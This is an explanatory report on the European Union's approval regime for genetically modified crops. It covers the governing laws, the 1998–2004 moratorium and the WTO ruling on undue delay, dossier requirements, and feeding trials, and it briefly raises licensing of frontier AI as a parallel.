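# The European Union's Approval Regime for Genetically Modified Crops, and Whether Frontier AI Could Face a Similar Gate

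## What the EU regulates and how the approval regime came about

Since 1990, the European Union has required a permit for every genetically modified (GM) crop before anyone may sell it or grow it there. Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's advisory agency on food risks, now assess each crop. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then decides on it together with the governments of the member states. EFSA usually finds the crops safe, but the governments almost never reach the majority they need to approve or reject one, so the decision falls to the Commission. Dozens of GM crops may now enter the EU as food and animal feed, but European farmers may plant only one.

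Many plant scientists and seed companies think the regime keeps out useful and harmless crops, while majorities in the European Parliament have repeatedly objected that the Commission approves too many. The regime is also relevant to a newer debate about whether governments should license frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) before release, because it is an approval gate with a long record.

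### Crops, events and traits

Breeders have always altered the genes of crops by crossing plants and keeping the offspring they wanted. But they can cross only plants that can breed with each other, which limits the traits they can introduce. Genetic engineers avoid this limit by changing the DNA of a plant cell directly and growing a whole plant from it. *When Law Governs Science* (Allmark, 2025), a thesis at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, distinguishes between transgenesis, which adds a gene from an unrelated species, cisgenesis, which adds a gene from the same species or a close relative, and gene editing, which deletes, inserts or silences chosen sequences. The GM crops that now cover large areas of farmland are transgenic.

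EU law identifies genetically modified organisms (GMOs) by how they were made. Directive 2001/18 defines a GMO as any organism other than a human being whose DNA has been changed in a way that "does not occur naturally" through mating or the ordinary reshuffling of genes. Breeders have long used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds. The directive counts the resulting plants as GMOs but exempts them because of their long record of safe use. American regulators, by contrast, look mainly at the characteristics of the finished plant.

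The EU issues a separate permit for each genetic "event" in a crop. An event is the insertion of a gene at a particular spot in a plant cell's genome, together with the line of plants descended from that cell. MON810, the only GM crop that EU farmers may grow, is an event in maize. Maize with the same gene at a different spot would be a different event and would need its own file and permit. Breeders also cross plants that carry different events, and the offspring, called a stack, needs a separate permit even if each parent already has one.

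Two traits account for most of the events in *Current approvals of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in the EU* (2026), a table kept by the laboratory-testing company Eurofins. One is insect resistance, in which the plant carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and makes a protein that kills certain insects when they eat the plant. This protects MON810 maize against the corn borer, a moth whose larvae tunnel through the stalks. Bayer's soybean MON 94637 makes two Bt proteins, which, according to the Thai FDA (2026), protect it against caterpillars such as the soybean looper.

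The other trait is herbicide tolerance, which lets a farmer spray a whole field with weedkiller and kill only the weeds. ISAAA's *EFSA GMO Panel Finds Herbicide Tolerant Soybean MON 94313 Safe* (2026) reports that MON 94313 tolerates four groups of herbicide. In the European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026), a resolution against one herbicide-tolerant maize, members argue that farmers who rely on a single weedkiller breed resistant weeds, then spray more to control them, which creates a "herbicide treadmill".

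### Permission to import and permission to grow

An import permit lets a company bring the harvested crop into the EU and sell it, or products made from it, as food or feed. A cultivation permit lets farmers in the EU sow the seed. Imported soya is milled or fed to animals, so the environmental concern is mostly about seed spilt on the way, whereas a crop grown in a field can interact with insects, weeds and neighbouring crops for a whole season.

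Most applicants get permission only to import. A typical notice, the European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025), covers one new maize and renewals for an oilseed rape, a soybean and another maize, all for food and feed but not for planting. By April 2015 the EU had authorised 58 GM products for food and feed, according to EUbusiness' *GMOs in the EU* (2015), which reprints a Commission briefing.

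The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) reports that only three GMOs had been authorised for cultivation in the EU since 1990, of which one, MON810, still had a permit. In 2013 farmers grew it on 148,660 hectares, or 1.5% of the EU's maize land, and more than nine-tenths of that area was in Spain. Allmark puts the more recent area below 100,000 hectares. Worldwide, GM crops covered about 206 million hectares in 27 countries in the early 2020s. In the United States, GM varieties cover 94% of the maize area and 96% of the soybean area.

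European farm animals eat large amounts of GM crops that European farmers may not plant. In 2013 imports, mostly soya, met over 60% of the EU's need for plant protein, and 90% of them came from countries where about nine-tenths of the soybean land was GM. The Commission attributed this to availability and price. Non-GM feed cost about €40 more per tonne on long contracts and up to €100 more on the spot market. Shoppers see few GM labels, because many retailers will not stock food that must carry one, and meat and milk from animals raised on GM feed are exempt.

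### The laws, from 1990 to 2026

EU law on GMOs consists of directives, which set aims that each member state must write into its own law, and regulations, which apply directly in every member state.

In 1990, Directive 90/220 introduced the requirement to obtain consent before releasing a GMO into the environment or putting one on the market. MON810 was approved in 1998 with the support of most governments. New approvals then stopped until 2004, though no legal act declared a halt. During that period, Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 directive. It still governs uses other than food and feed, notably cultivation. Applicants must submit, among other things, a plan for monitoring the crop's effects on the environment.

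The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003) followed, and companies now file most applications under it. It covers food, feed, and the cultivation of crops that will be used for either. It made EFSA, then a new agency, responsible for the scientific assessment. It also removed GM food from a 1997 regulation on novel foods, which had let producers sell some products after only notifying the authorities if the products were substantially equivalent to existing ones. Sellers must label food or feed if GM material makes up more than 0.9% of any ingredient. At or below that level, they can omit the label only if the material's presence was accidental or technically unavoidable.

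Since Directive 2015/412, a member state may ban the cultivation of approved crops on its territory for reasons other than safety, such as land-use planning or farm policy. The latest law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), applies from July 2028 and exempts many gene-edited plants from the GMO rules, but not those edited to tolerate herbicides or kill insects. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), a post on a site for legal scholars, calls this the most radical change to EU GMO rules in three decades. That seems fair for gene editing, but the law leaves the rules unchanged for transgenic crops, including the maize and soya that make up the bulk of the approvals.

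### The path of one application

Bayer's soybean MON 94637 went through the import procedure between 2024 and 2026. The company applied to the competent authority in the Netherlands on 24 January 2024, according to the European Commission's decision *authorising the placing on the market of products* (2026). It could have applied in any member state. At this stage the national authority does little more than acknowledge the application within 14 days and pass it to EFSA, which informs the other governments and publishes a summary.

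Under the 2003 regulation, a GMO can be authorised for food only if the applicant has shown that it does not harm health or the environment, does not mislead consumers and is not nutritionally worse than the food it would replace. The applicant supplies the safety studies and compares the crop with its conventional counterpart, a similar non-GM product with a well-established history of safe use. It also provides samples and a laboratory method for detecting the specific genetic modification, and an EU reference laboratory tests that method. Applicants must also include a reasoned statement that the food raises no ethical or religious concerns, or propose a label that mentions them.

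EFSA then carries out the risk assessment. It aims to finish within six months but gets more time whenever it asks the applicant for more information. National authorities have three months to comment. EFSA may ask one of them to do the environmental part of the assessment for an import, and must do so for seed that farmers will plant. EFSA adopted its opinion on MON 94637 on 1 July 2025, about seventeen months after Bayer applied. It found the soybean as safe as its conventional counterpart, as the European Parliament's *Resolution on the draft Commission implementing decision* (2026) acknowledges.

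After EFSA gives its scientific opinion, the political step, risk management, begins. The Commission has three months from the opinion to put a draft decision to the Standing Committee, where representatives of the member states vote. The Commission may depart from the opinion and may weigh "other legitimate factors", as long as it explains any departure. Approving or rejecting the draft takes a qualified majority of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. If there is no such majority either way, the Commission may take the draft to the Appeal Committee, where higher-level representatives vote again. If that vote is also inconclusive, the result is "no opinion" and the Commission decides alone. The Commission renewed the authorisation of the maize stack NK603 × T25 this way on 29 June 2026, after the Standing Committee gave no opinion on 27 April and the Appeal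 Committee gave none on 2 June.

The Commission could formally refuse at that point, but it thinks it has little room to do so. Because no one can sell a GMO without a permit, the Commission interprets EU case law as requiring it to answer every valid application within a reasonable time. It has also found no way to justify an EU-wide ban on a product that EFSA considers safe.

The European Parliament has no vote in the approval process, but it can object. In April 2026 it objected to the soybean MON 94637 by 412 votes to 145, with 11 abstentions, but the Commission authorised it on 2 June. Such authorisations last ten years, and the holder can renew them.

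### The precautionary principle

The requirement for proof before sale is based on the precautionary principle, which the EU treaties mention in connection with the environment but do not define. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives the fullest official account. Under it, regulators may act against a danger before science has confirmed it if someone has identified a potentially harmful effect and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, has not determined the risk with sufficient certainty. Politicians then decide whether to act, because how much risk a society will accept is an "eminently political" matter.

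The Commission set limits on this power. A measure must be proportionate to the EU's chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk. A total ban will be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. Officials should treat comparable cases alike and compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting with those of doing nothing, giving health priority over economics. They must also keep every measure under review. A measure may stay in place only while the data remain incomplete or inconclusive and the risk still seems too high, and research must continue in the meantime. One stated purpose of these limits was to stop governments from using precaution to disguise protectionism.

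The Commission also described prior approval, already the rule for medicines, pesticides and food additives, as one way of applying the principle. Prior approval reverses the usual burden of proof, because the law treats a product as dangerous until the producer shows otherwise. But the Commission added that lawmakers could not make this a general rule.

Both camps in the GMO dispute can quote this document. Critics of the regime point to the document's conditions. They argue that little uncertainty remains once EFSA finds a soybean as safe as ordinary soya, and that a rule that never loosens as evidence accumulates looks like a failure of review. Defenders reply that EFSA's opinions leave questions open. In its NK603 × T25 resolution, the European Parliament complains that EFSA's assessment included no long-term toxicological studies and that its GMO panel does not examine the residues that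 herbicides leave on the plants. Under the Commission's own guidance, decision-makers should also take account of minority scientific views if the scientists who hold them are reputable. The complaint about residues is a reasonable objection to the scope of the assessment, but it cannot explain the vote against MON 94637, a soybean modified for insect resistance.

### The charge of gridlock

The regime's strongest critics argue that politics has overridden science. They say governments block crops that experts have cleared, for reasons unrelated to safety, and that people have lost harvests, and some have died, as a result.

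The claim that governments oppose GM crops for political rather than scientific reasons has good support, some of it from the Commission. Its 2015 review found that the issues raised by opposing governments were "most often not based on scientific considerations". The Commission is not neutral, since it has to sign the unpopular permits, but governments have seldom hidden that they are responding to voters. It is less clear whether this amounts to overriding science. The 2003 regulation allows for factors other than EFSA's opinion, and the Commission's account of precaution leaves politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable. The rules therefore allow a minister to vote no because the public dislikes GM food, even if that may be bad policy.

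The regime subjects GM imports to delay, paperwork and uncertainty, but it does not block them. When governments have failed to agree, the result has repeatedly been a permit, and the feed trade relies on GM soya. The word "block" fits cultivation far better, with three authorisations since 1990 and one still in use. Allmark adds that field trials in the EU have fallen steeply since the 1990s and that companies have moved research elsewhere. He links this to compliance costs, long approval times and an unfavourable legal climate, but these arrived at the same time as hostile consumers and wary retailers, and a literature review cannot separate their effects.

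This evidence is not enough to show that the regime has caused deaths. A Spanish or French farmer without a new insect-resistant maize may lose income, but nobody in the EU starves for lack of it. If the regime has caused deaths, it has done so mostly in poorer countries, by discouraging their governments from approving GM crops or developers from creating them. Showing this would require tracing the delay of a particular crop in a particular country back to decisions made in Europe.

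## The halt in approvals from 1998 to 2004 and the WTO ruling on undue delay

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the EU approved no new GM product. Although no law required the halt, five governments announced they would hold up new permits, the Commission chose not to override them, and applications stalled while the EU rewrote its rules. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a panel found in 2006 that the EU had delayed its decisions without good reason.

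### How approvals stopped without a law

Under Directive 90/220, a company applied to one member state, whose authority assessed the product first. If another government or the Commission objected, the Commission drafted a decision and put it to a committee of national representatives. If the draft did not win a qualified majority there, it went to the Council, where ministers had three months to decide. If they did not, the Commission could adopt the draft itself, and the authority that had received the application then gave its written consent. The law set no limit on how long the whole process could take, according to the trade lawyer Daniel Wüger in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (2006).

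The EU approved more than ten products this way, according to USTR, the US government's trade office. The last approvals, in October 1998, were for carnations.

On 24 and 25 June 1999, environment ministers agreed on the outline of a law to replace the directive. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg thought it too weak. In a declaration preserved in the Danish Parliament's papers, they asked the Commission to propose full rules for labelling and tracing GMOs. Until such rules existed, they would take steps to have "any new authorisations for growing and placing on the market suspended". They also wanted tighter risk assessment and said that the public and the market had to regain confidence. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden promised in a separate statement to take a thoroughly precautionary approach to new applications, so twelve of the fifteen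 governments had now signalled reluctance.

The five countries could block any draft on their own. The Council weighted votes by country size, and the five held 30 of the 87 votes when 26 were enough to block. But the Commission could still approve a crop alone once the Council's three months had run out, so the halt could not have lasted if the Commission had used that power.

At first the Commission resisted the halt. Ritt Bjerregaard, the outgoing environment commissioner, said that a general suspension "does not appear to be a practical way forward", according to the environmental news site edie's *Commission challenges the GMO Moratorium*, and the Commission went on proposing approvals. Bjerregaard's successor, Margot Wallström, preferred to wait. In December 2000 she expected no government to consider ending the halt until further draft laws had been proposed, according to a news report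 reposted in GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*. Some governments had also banned crops that the EU had already approved. Wallström told Reuters, in an interview reposted by the American farm-policy institute IATP, that the Commission should "avoid taking these countries to court" while it was looking for new solutions. The Commission needed those same governments to pass the new laws, so it made some sense not to fight them over the old ones, but this harmed companies that had applied under rules still in force.

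Their applications stalled at several stages. Wüger describes member states repeatedly asking applicants for more information. Many companies agreed to meet parts of the new directive before it took effect, then had to update their files and go through reassessment once it did. Some products cleared every other stage, but the national authority withheld its written consent. The authorities had little legal excuse for this. According to a summary on InforMEA, the UN's environmental law portal, the EU's Court of Justice had interpreted the directive as requiring an authority to consent after a favourable Commission decision, unless there was new evidence of risk.

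### What ended the halt

The EU met the five governments' demands in stages. Directive 2001/18, adopted in March 2001, took effect in October 2002. In September 2003 the EU adopted the food and feed regulation and a second regulation on labelling and tracing GMOs through the supply chain. The food and feed regulation began to apply in April 2004. In May 2004 the Commission authorised Bt11 sweet maize, an insect-resistant variety, for sale as food.

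Even with the new laws, ministers failed to reach a majority for or against GM products, and in early 2006 Wüger noted that every approval since the halt had come from the Commission acting alone. The Commission had held this power throughout the halt and was now willing to use it again. It could tell critics that the labelling and tracing rules they had asked for were in place.

### The complaints of the United States, Canada and Argentina

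The United States and Canada opened the WTO case on 13 May 2003, and Argentina joined a day later. They relied mainly on the SPS Agreement, the WTO treaty on "sanitary and phytosanitary" measures, which governments take to protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as contaminated food, pests and disease. The treaty lets governments choose how much protection they want but requires them to have scientific support for their measures.

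The three countries challenged the general halt, the delays to 27 specific products, and nine national bans on crops the EU had already approved. They did not dispute the EU's right to require approval before sale. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a chronology of the dispute, they claimed that the halt had restricted their exports since October 1998. They alleged that the EU had acted without risk assessments or sufficient evidence, had drawn arbitrary distinctions between products, and had failed to publish the moratorium. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States also told the panel that the halt had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research. The panel did not need to assess that claim to decide the case.

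The EU "categorically denied" that any moratorium existed. It admitted only that approvals had slowed, which it said was because authorities had needed more information from applicants and lawmakers had been writing better rules. This position was hard to defend after five governments had announced their intentions in an official declaration.

The WTO panel, set up on 29 August 2003, took three years instead of the usual six months, partly because all four parties asked for more time and the panel consulted scientific experts. It sent the parties an interim report in February 2006 and published the final report on 29 September. The WTO's members adopted it on 21 November, and none of the parties appealed.

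### What counts as undue delay

The panel found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003. It was general because it covered every pending application, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. The panel attributed it to the group of five governments, the Commission, or both, according to InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006). The gap in approvals was longer than the moratorium the panel found. The last approval came eight months before June 1999, the month of the declaration, and the next came nine months after August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel.

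The EU had thereby breached Article 8 of the SPS Agreement and the first clause of its Annex C(1)(a). Article 8 requires governments to follow Annex C whenever they check whether a product meets their health rules, and the clause requires them to begin and finish such checks "without undue delay". A country may make a product wait for permission, but its officials must work on the application, reach a decision and be able to justify the time they take.

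No panel had interpreted "undue delay" before. All the parties accepted that the reasons for a delay mattered as well as its length, so the standard sets no fixed number of months. A regulator waiting for a missing toxicity study has a reason tied to the product, unlike a government that has decided to hold back every application regardless of what the file contains. The wish for better legislation applied to all products alike, and the panel did not accept it as a reason to leave existing procedures unfinished.

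The panel then examined the 27 products individually and found undue delay in 24. Undue delay was the only claim about the approval process that the complainants won. The panel rejected the other claims it decided about the moratorium and the individual delays. These included Argentina's claim of discrimination against imports, which failed because Argentina had not shown that the EU treated the crops differently for being foreign.

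### Why the moratorium escaped scientific review

The complainants had wanted the panel to treat the moratorium itself as an SPS measure. The EU would then have had to support it with a risk assessment of GMOs as a group, since the halt covered all of them. That would have brought the panel close to ruling on whether genetic engineering is dangerous.

The WTO panel ruled on narrower grounds. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *From 800 pages to 1* (2006) reports that the EU's approval procedures were SPS measures, but that the moratorium was only a decision about how to run them. The EU had postponed its final answers rather than imposing a requirement on the crops in order to reach a chosen level of health protection, so the treaty's scientific tests did not apply to the halt.

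Trade lawyers questioned the distinction between delaying approval and imposing a provisional ban. *What is an SPS measure?* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2006) describes the line between them as so fine "as to threaten to disappear". *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, goes further, arguing that the EU had in effect banned all biotech products. An exporter loses the sale whether approval is delayed or the crop is banned. The distinction also seems to reward evasion, since a government that bans a crop openly must produce a risk assessment, while one that never decides faces only an order to speed up.

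The panel's order to decide faster matters more than it seems to, because a government that has to answer must either approve the crop or refuse it, and a refusal needs scientific support. In principle, the ruling therefore stops governments from using delay to avoid justifying a refusal. In practice, an exporting country has to litigate over the delay first and then over the refusal, and the first step alone took the complainants more than three years.

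### The six states' bans

The WTO panel applied a scientific test to the national bans that it had not applied to the moratorium. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had each invoked a safeguard clause, which lets a member state suspend an approved GMO on new evidence of risk. The EU accepted that these bans were SPS measures and defended them under Article 5.7, which permits provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment.

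The Commission's lawyers defended the bans in Geneva, although the EU's own scientific committees had assessed the crops, then reviewed the evidence behind the bans and found that it did not justify them. The panel concluded that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment, so Article 5.7 did not apply, and that none of the six governments had based its ban on such an assessment. The EU had therefore breached Article 5.1, which requires a risk assessment, and by implication Article 2.2, which forbids governments to maintain measures without sufficient scientific evidence.

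The panel found, for example, that the studies Austria cited for its ban on MON810 raised the possibility of harm without evaluating how likely it was. The treaty's definition of a risk assessment requires that evaluation. In one laboratory study, monarch butterfly caterpillars ate pollen from a different Bt maize. Two others were on lacewings, insects that prey on crop pests, and the researchers had warned against drawing conclusions about real fields.

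This is a demanding standard for a government that wants to act on an early warning, because new studies usually cast doubt on an existing assessment before anyone has produced a full replacement. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel rulings, loosened the standard in October 2008 in a separate dispute over hormone-treated beef. It ruled that a government may act provisionally if new evidence from a respected source makes it doubtful that the existing science still allows an objective assessment. Austria might have struggled to meet even this looser standard. When it banned another maize, T25, in April 2000, the EU's scientific committee examined its evidence within months and found nothing new that would change the original assessment.

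### Safety, precaution and the panel's silence

Lim Li Ching and Lim Li Lin of the Third World Network, a campaign group sceptical of GM crops, note in *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* (2006) that the panel did not examine whether GM products are safe in general, whether they are "like" their conventional counterparts, or whether the EU's scientific committees had reached the right conclusions. It also did not examine whether the EU's approval law complied with WTO rules, because nobody had asked it to.

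The panel also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle had become part of general international law, because it could resolve the case without doing so. The EU argued that the principle had. The United States replied that it had no single agreed formulation and was at most an "approach". The panel noted in its report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), that no international court had recognised the principle as binding and that legal scholars disagreed. The Appellate Body had also left the question open in 1998, though it had added that governments could not use the principle to excuse a breach of the SPS Agreement.

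The EU had also cited the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a UN treaty that allows a country to restrict GMO imports when the science is uncertain. The panel did not rely on it, partly because the United States had never joined. GMWatch's *WTO GM ruling threatens precautionary approach* (2006) quoted campaigners who saw this as an attack on precaution. Lim and Lim were less alarmed, noting that the panel had faulted the EU for failing to apply its own rules properly and that governments could still write strict laws and reject applications. Lim and Lim had the better reading of the moratorium, but the campaigners' alarm makes more sense for the national bans, where the panel gave governments little room to act on doubts that their own experts did not share.

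### How the dispute ended

By the time the panel ruled, the EU had been approving GM products for more than two years. In its final report, the panel asked the EU to end the moratorium if it had not already done so. A Commission official told reporters that the panel had recognised the halt was over and called the result "a mixed bag", according to a press report reposted by Our World Is Not for Sale, a network critical of the WTO.

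The EU agreed to comply within a year and then negotiated extensions. Canada settled in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010, and each accepted regular talks with the EU about market access for biotech crops. The United States asked in January 2008 for permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions. The EU objected, which sent the matter to arbitration, and the two sides agreed to suspend the proceedings on 18 February 2008. The US trade office still lists the dispute as pending.

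The dispute continues in monthly exchanges at the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body. In December 2010 the EU reported that it had authorised 34 GMOs since the panel began, and the United States replied that it had authorised none since August (WTO, 2010). In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), American officials still complained of "undue delays" and asked for final approval of every product that had passed EFSA's assessment. In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), EU officials answered that the ruling does not cover their approval system.

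The EU and the United States both claim more from the ruling than it supports. The EU is right that the panel left its approval law alone, but it must still handle every application under that law without undue delay. The American demand also goes beyond the ruling, because Annex C entitles an exporter to a timely decision, not necessarily a favourable one. But the complaint about speed has substance. Eleven months passed between EFSA's favourable opinion on the soybean MON 94637 and its authorisation, though the Commission's draft decision was due within three.

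The ruling appears to have changed the EU's conduct little. The complaint of May 2003 may have put pressure on the Commission, but the laws that the five governments had demanded were already in progress, and approvals resumed as soon as the food and feed regulation applied. They did not become more frequent after the ruling. The EU's own figure for 2003 to 2010 averages a little under five authorisations a year, and in December 2025 USTR counted five since the start of that year. National bans outlasted the ruling, and since 2015 governments have not needed a safety argument to forbid cultivation. The EU has not repeated the general halt, but when the Commission explains why it must answer every application, it cites EU case law rather than the WTO ruling.

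## What applicants must prove and how long assessment takes

Under the WTO panel's standard, a regulator waiting for a missing safety study has a good reason to delay its decision. Such waits take up a large part of the years that a GM crop spends in the EU's system. Their length depends heavily on how much evidence the rules require, and the requirements have grown since EFSA began its work.

### The contents of a dossier

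An application begins with molecular characterisation, in which the company shows which DNA entered the plant, where it sits in the genome, whether later generations inherit it unchanged and how much of the new protein the plant makes. Some newer crops rely on RNA interference, in which short strands of RNA silence a gene, and assessors also want to know whether the strands could silence the wrong gene. Under guidance from early 2025, companies should search by computer for accidental matches among the plant's own gene transcripts. EFSA (2026) told companies at a meeting in March that the search must cover every RNA fragment of 21 units that the plant could produce.

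The dossier centers on a comparison between the modified plant and its conventional counterpart, ideally a variety with almost the same genes apart from the insertion. The company grows both plants in field trials and compares their nutrients, natural toxins, growth and yield. If they differ in a way the breeders did not intend, assessors ask whether the difference matters for health. Otherwise, the new protein is the main thing left to examine. Applicants for import permits usually rely on trials outside the EU and reuse some data from their American applications.

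To test toxicity, laboratories feed the purified protein to rodents in doses far above what a person could get from eating the crop. They cannot do this with the whole food, because a rat can eat only a limited amount of maize and too much unbalances its diet. To assess allergenicity, applicants compare the protein's structure with those of known allergens and test how quickly digestive enzymes break it down. No single test can predict an allergy, so assessors weigh the results together.

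The environmental part is much longer for a crop that farmers will plant than for an import. It can include laboratory tests, exposure calculations and field studies, for example on insects that the crop is not meant to kill. The dossier ends with a plan for monitoring the crop after approval. Case-specific monitoring follows up a risk that the assessment identified, while general surveillance is meant to detect unpredicted effects. In January 2024 an EFSA working group recommended that companies describe their surveillance methods in more detail. EFSA now encourages every company with a pending application or renewal to submit an updated plan, with an annex on how traders and processors keep the crop from escaping into the environment.

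### From guidance to binding rules

At first, EFSA set out most of these expectations in guidance, which it expanded in 2006 and again in 2011. The Commission then turned much of the 2011 guidance into law with Implementing Regulation 503/2013. The regulation also requires every application for a single event to include a 90-day study in which rodents eat the whole GM food, a test EFSA had recommended only for some crops.

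EFSA had regarded this study as an extra, for cases in which the earlier comparisons left doubts. In a draft from September 2012, the European Commission (2012) wrote that it had not been able to define precisely how much uncertainty should trigger the study, so it based the requirement on the need for a high level of protection. Garcia-Alonso, Alcalde and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities in the regulatory landscape of genetically modified crops*, offer another explanation, that the Commission hoped the study would help governments agree. Most of these writers work for companies that apply, including Syngenta, BASF, Bayer and Corteva, so they have an interest in calling the requirement political. If the Commission did hope for this, it was disappointed, because the committees kept returning "no opinion".

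Article 5(2) of the regulation lets applicants omit studies that are scientifically unnecessary or technically impossible, but Garcia-Alonso and colleagues report that EFSA rarely accepts such requests. Their best example is TC1507, an insect-resistant maize. A 90-day rat study from 2002 had followed the international guidelines of the time, and EFSA had accepted it for the original approval and for several stacks. When companies applied for more stacks containing TC1507 in 2015, EFSA asked for a new rat study because the old one did not meet guidance that EFSA had issued in 2014. The maize was the same, and Europeans had been importing it for years. It is hard to see what another rat study could add, although a regulator may fairly want better-designed studies.

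### The Séralini study

The regulation was still a draft when the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published a two-year rat study in September 2012. The study used 200 rats. Some ate NK603, a maize that tolerates the herbicide glyphosate, others were given the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, and others received both. The team reported more tumours and earlier deaths in these rats than in the controls. But each group contained only ten animals of each sex, and the strain is prone to tumours in old age, so a few chance cases could account for the differences. In November 2012, EFSA concluded that the study's design and analysis were too poor to support its claims. The journal retracted the paper a year later. Its editor called the results inconclusive but did not allege fraud, and another journal republished the paper in 2014.

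The Commission had already made the case for a compulsory feeding test in a draft from the same week as the Séralini study, so the study did not create that requirement. It had a clearer effect on research funding. The EU soon paid for a new two-year trial of NK603, and the call for proposals cited the study by title as a source of public concern.

Mampuys (2020), in *The Deadlock in European GM Crop Authorisations as a Wicked Problem*, calls such papers "alarming studies". Mampuys worked for the Dutch government's advisory commission on genetic modification when the Séralini paper appeared, and doubts that further assessment can settle the disputes they cause. People who argue about the design of a rat study are often also arguing about who should do safety research and whether the crops are worth having. The two EU research projects from these years are a good test of that view.

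### What the EU's own feeding trials found

The first project, GRACE, ran for three and a half years from June 2012, with 19 partners in 13 countries. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, the scientists fed rats MON810 maize in four 90-day trials and one year-long trial. Maize made up a third of each diet, and either all or a third of that maize was GM. Control rats ate a nearly identical non-GM variety.

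In the two main 90-day trials, the scientists found many statistically significant differences in blood values and organ weights. These did not recur in the two smaller trials or in the first 90 days of the year-long one, and the scientists concluded that the GM maize had not caused them. The year-long trial added no relevant information. The scientists recommended feeding trials only where an earlier comparison had raised a specific concern that the trial could test. They argued that a routine trial with no such hypothesis mostly turns up random differences, and that its value does not justify the use of animals.

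Bauer-Panskus and Then (2014), two researchers at Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, objected in *Comments regarding the GRACE publication* that the GRACE project had not assessed its data thoroughly enough to support its finding of no harm. GMWatch accused the project of spin and said that longer trials were far more likely to reveal problems.

The second project, G-TwYST, ran such a trial. Between 2014 and 2018 its scientists fed rats NK603 maize, grown with and without Roundup, in two 90-day trials and one two-year trial. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the project reports 25 significant differences in 320 comparisons for the first 90-day trial and 46 in 648 for the second. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 16 and 32. The excess is small, and since many of the measurements are related, one chance deviation can produce several significant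 differences.

In the two-year trial, male rats on the highest dose of Roundup-treated NK603 died at a significantly higher rate than the control males. The scientists attributed this to overeating, which shortens rats' lives, and these males were heavier in the second half of the trial. But the rats that lived to the end had eaten about as much as the controls, so the explanation is not conclusive. Two other findings are better reasons to doubt that the maize was responsible. The extra deaths came from pituitary tumours, yet these males did not develop such tumours more often than the controls. Of the eight groups that ate NK603, only two had a higher death rate than their controls, while five had a lower one.

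EFSA has also noted in slides that a French project, GMO90+, came to the same view of 90-day trials without a hypothesis. These findings support dropping the routine requirement, though they rest on two maize events. GRACE had also planned to test a GM potato, but the partner that was to provide it withdrew. If whole-food trials are too crude to add much to the safety case, a clean result from one also offers only modest reassurance.

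The Commission was supposed to review the requirement by mid-2016 in light of these projects, but in October 2025 Garcia-Alonso and colleagues still listed it among the obligations for every new single event. A likely reason it remains is that few politicians want to tell a sceptical public that the EU will ask for less testing.

### How the clock stops

The clock on EFSA's six-month target stops when EFSA asks an applicant for additional data and restarts only when the answer is complete. A company that needs longer can request an extension. EFSA judges the first two requests on the company's reasons, but it grants a third only if the company asked before the deadline and the cause of the delay was beyond its control. If no answer comes, the panel finishes its opinion with the information it has, and the company can withdraw and apply again later. Some companies wait years for the clock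 to start, according to Garcia-Alonso and colleagues, because EFSA first checks that the dossier is complete and puts it on hold if anything is missing.

Clock stops greatly lengthened the assessment of GA21, a glyphosate-tolerant maize from the Swiss company Syngenta. *Political influences on biotechnology-based innovation for European agriculture* (Mastroeni, Mittra and Tait, 2019) traces its application for cultivation through Syngenta's own files, as part of a project run jointly with the company. EFSA declared the application valid in October 2008, and the Czech environment ministry took on the environmental assessment, which should have lasted six months. The clock stopped three times at the ministry's request between February 2009 and November 2011, for a total of 715 working days. More than three years passed, but the clock ran for only four or five months.

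The Commission tends to attribute long assessments to the time applicants need to answer questions, and for GA21 this was partly true. But Syngenta answered the second round of questions on 21 July 2010 and the clock did not restart until October, so the regulator was responsible for at least some of the stopped time. The third and longest stop involved a disagreement over whether Syngenta had to address farmers' overuse of glyphosate in the crop's file. The ministry wanted it to do so, including through a guide for growers, while Syngenta thought the issue belonged in the separate approval of the herbicide.

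### The questions from the member states

EFSA must address every comment national authorities make on an application. Mastroeni and colleagues sorted the comments on GA21 and on Bt11, an insect-resistant Syngenta maize, into four types.

| Type of comment | Bt11 | GA21 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for more data or clarification | 41 | 26 |
| Challenge to the rigour of a study or conclusion | 17 | 43 |
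| Pointer to other relevant data | 13 | 10 |
| Disagreement with part of the submission | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 73 | 84 |

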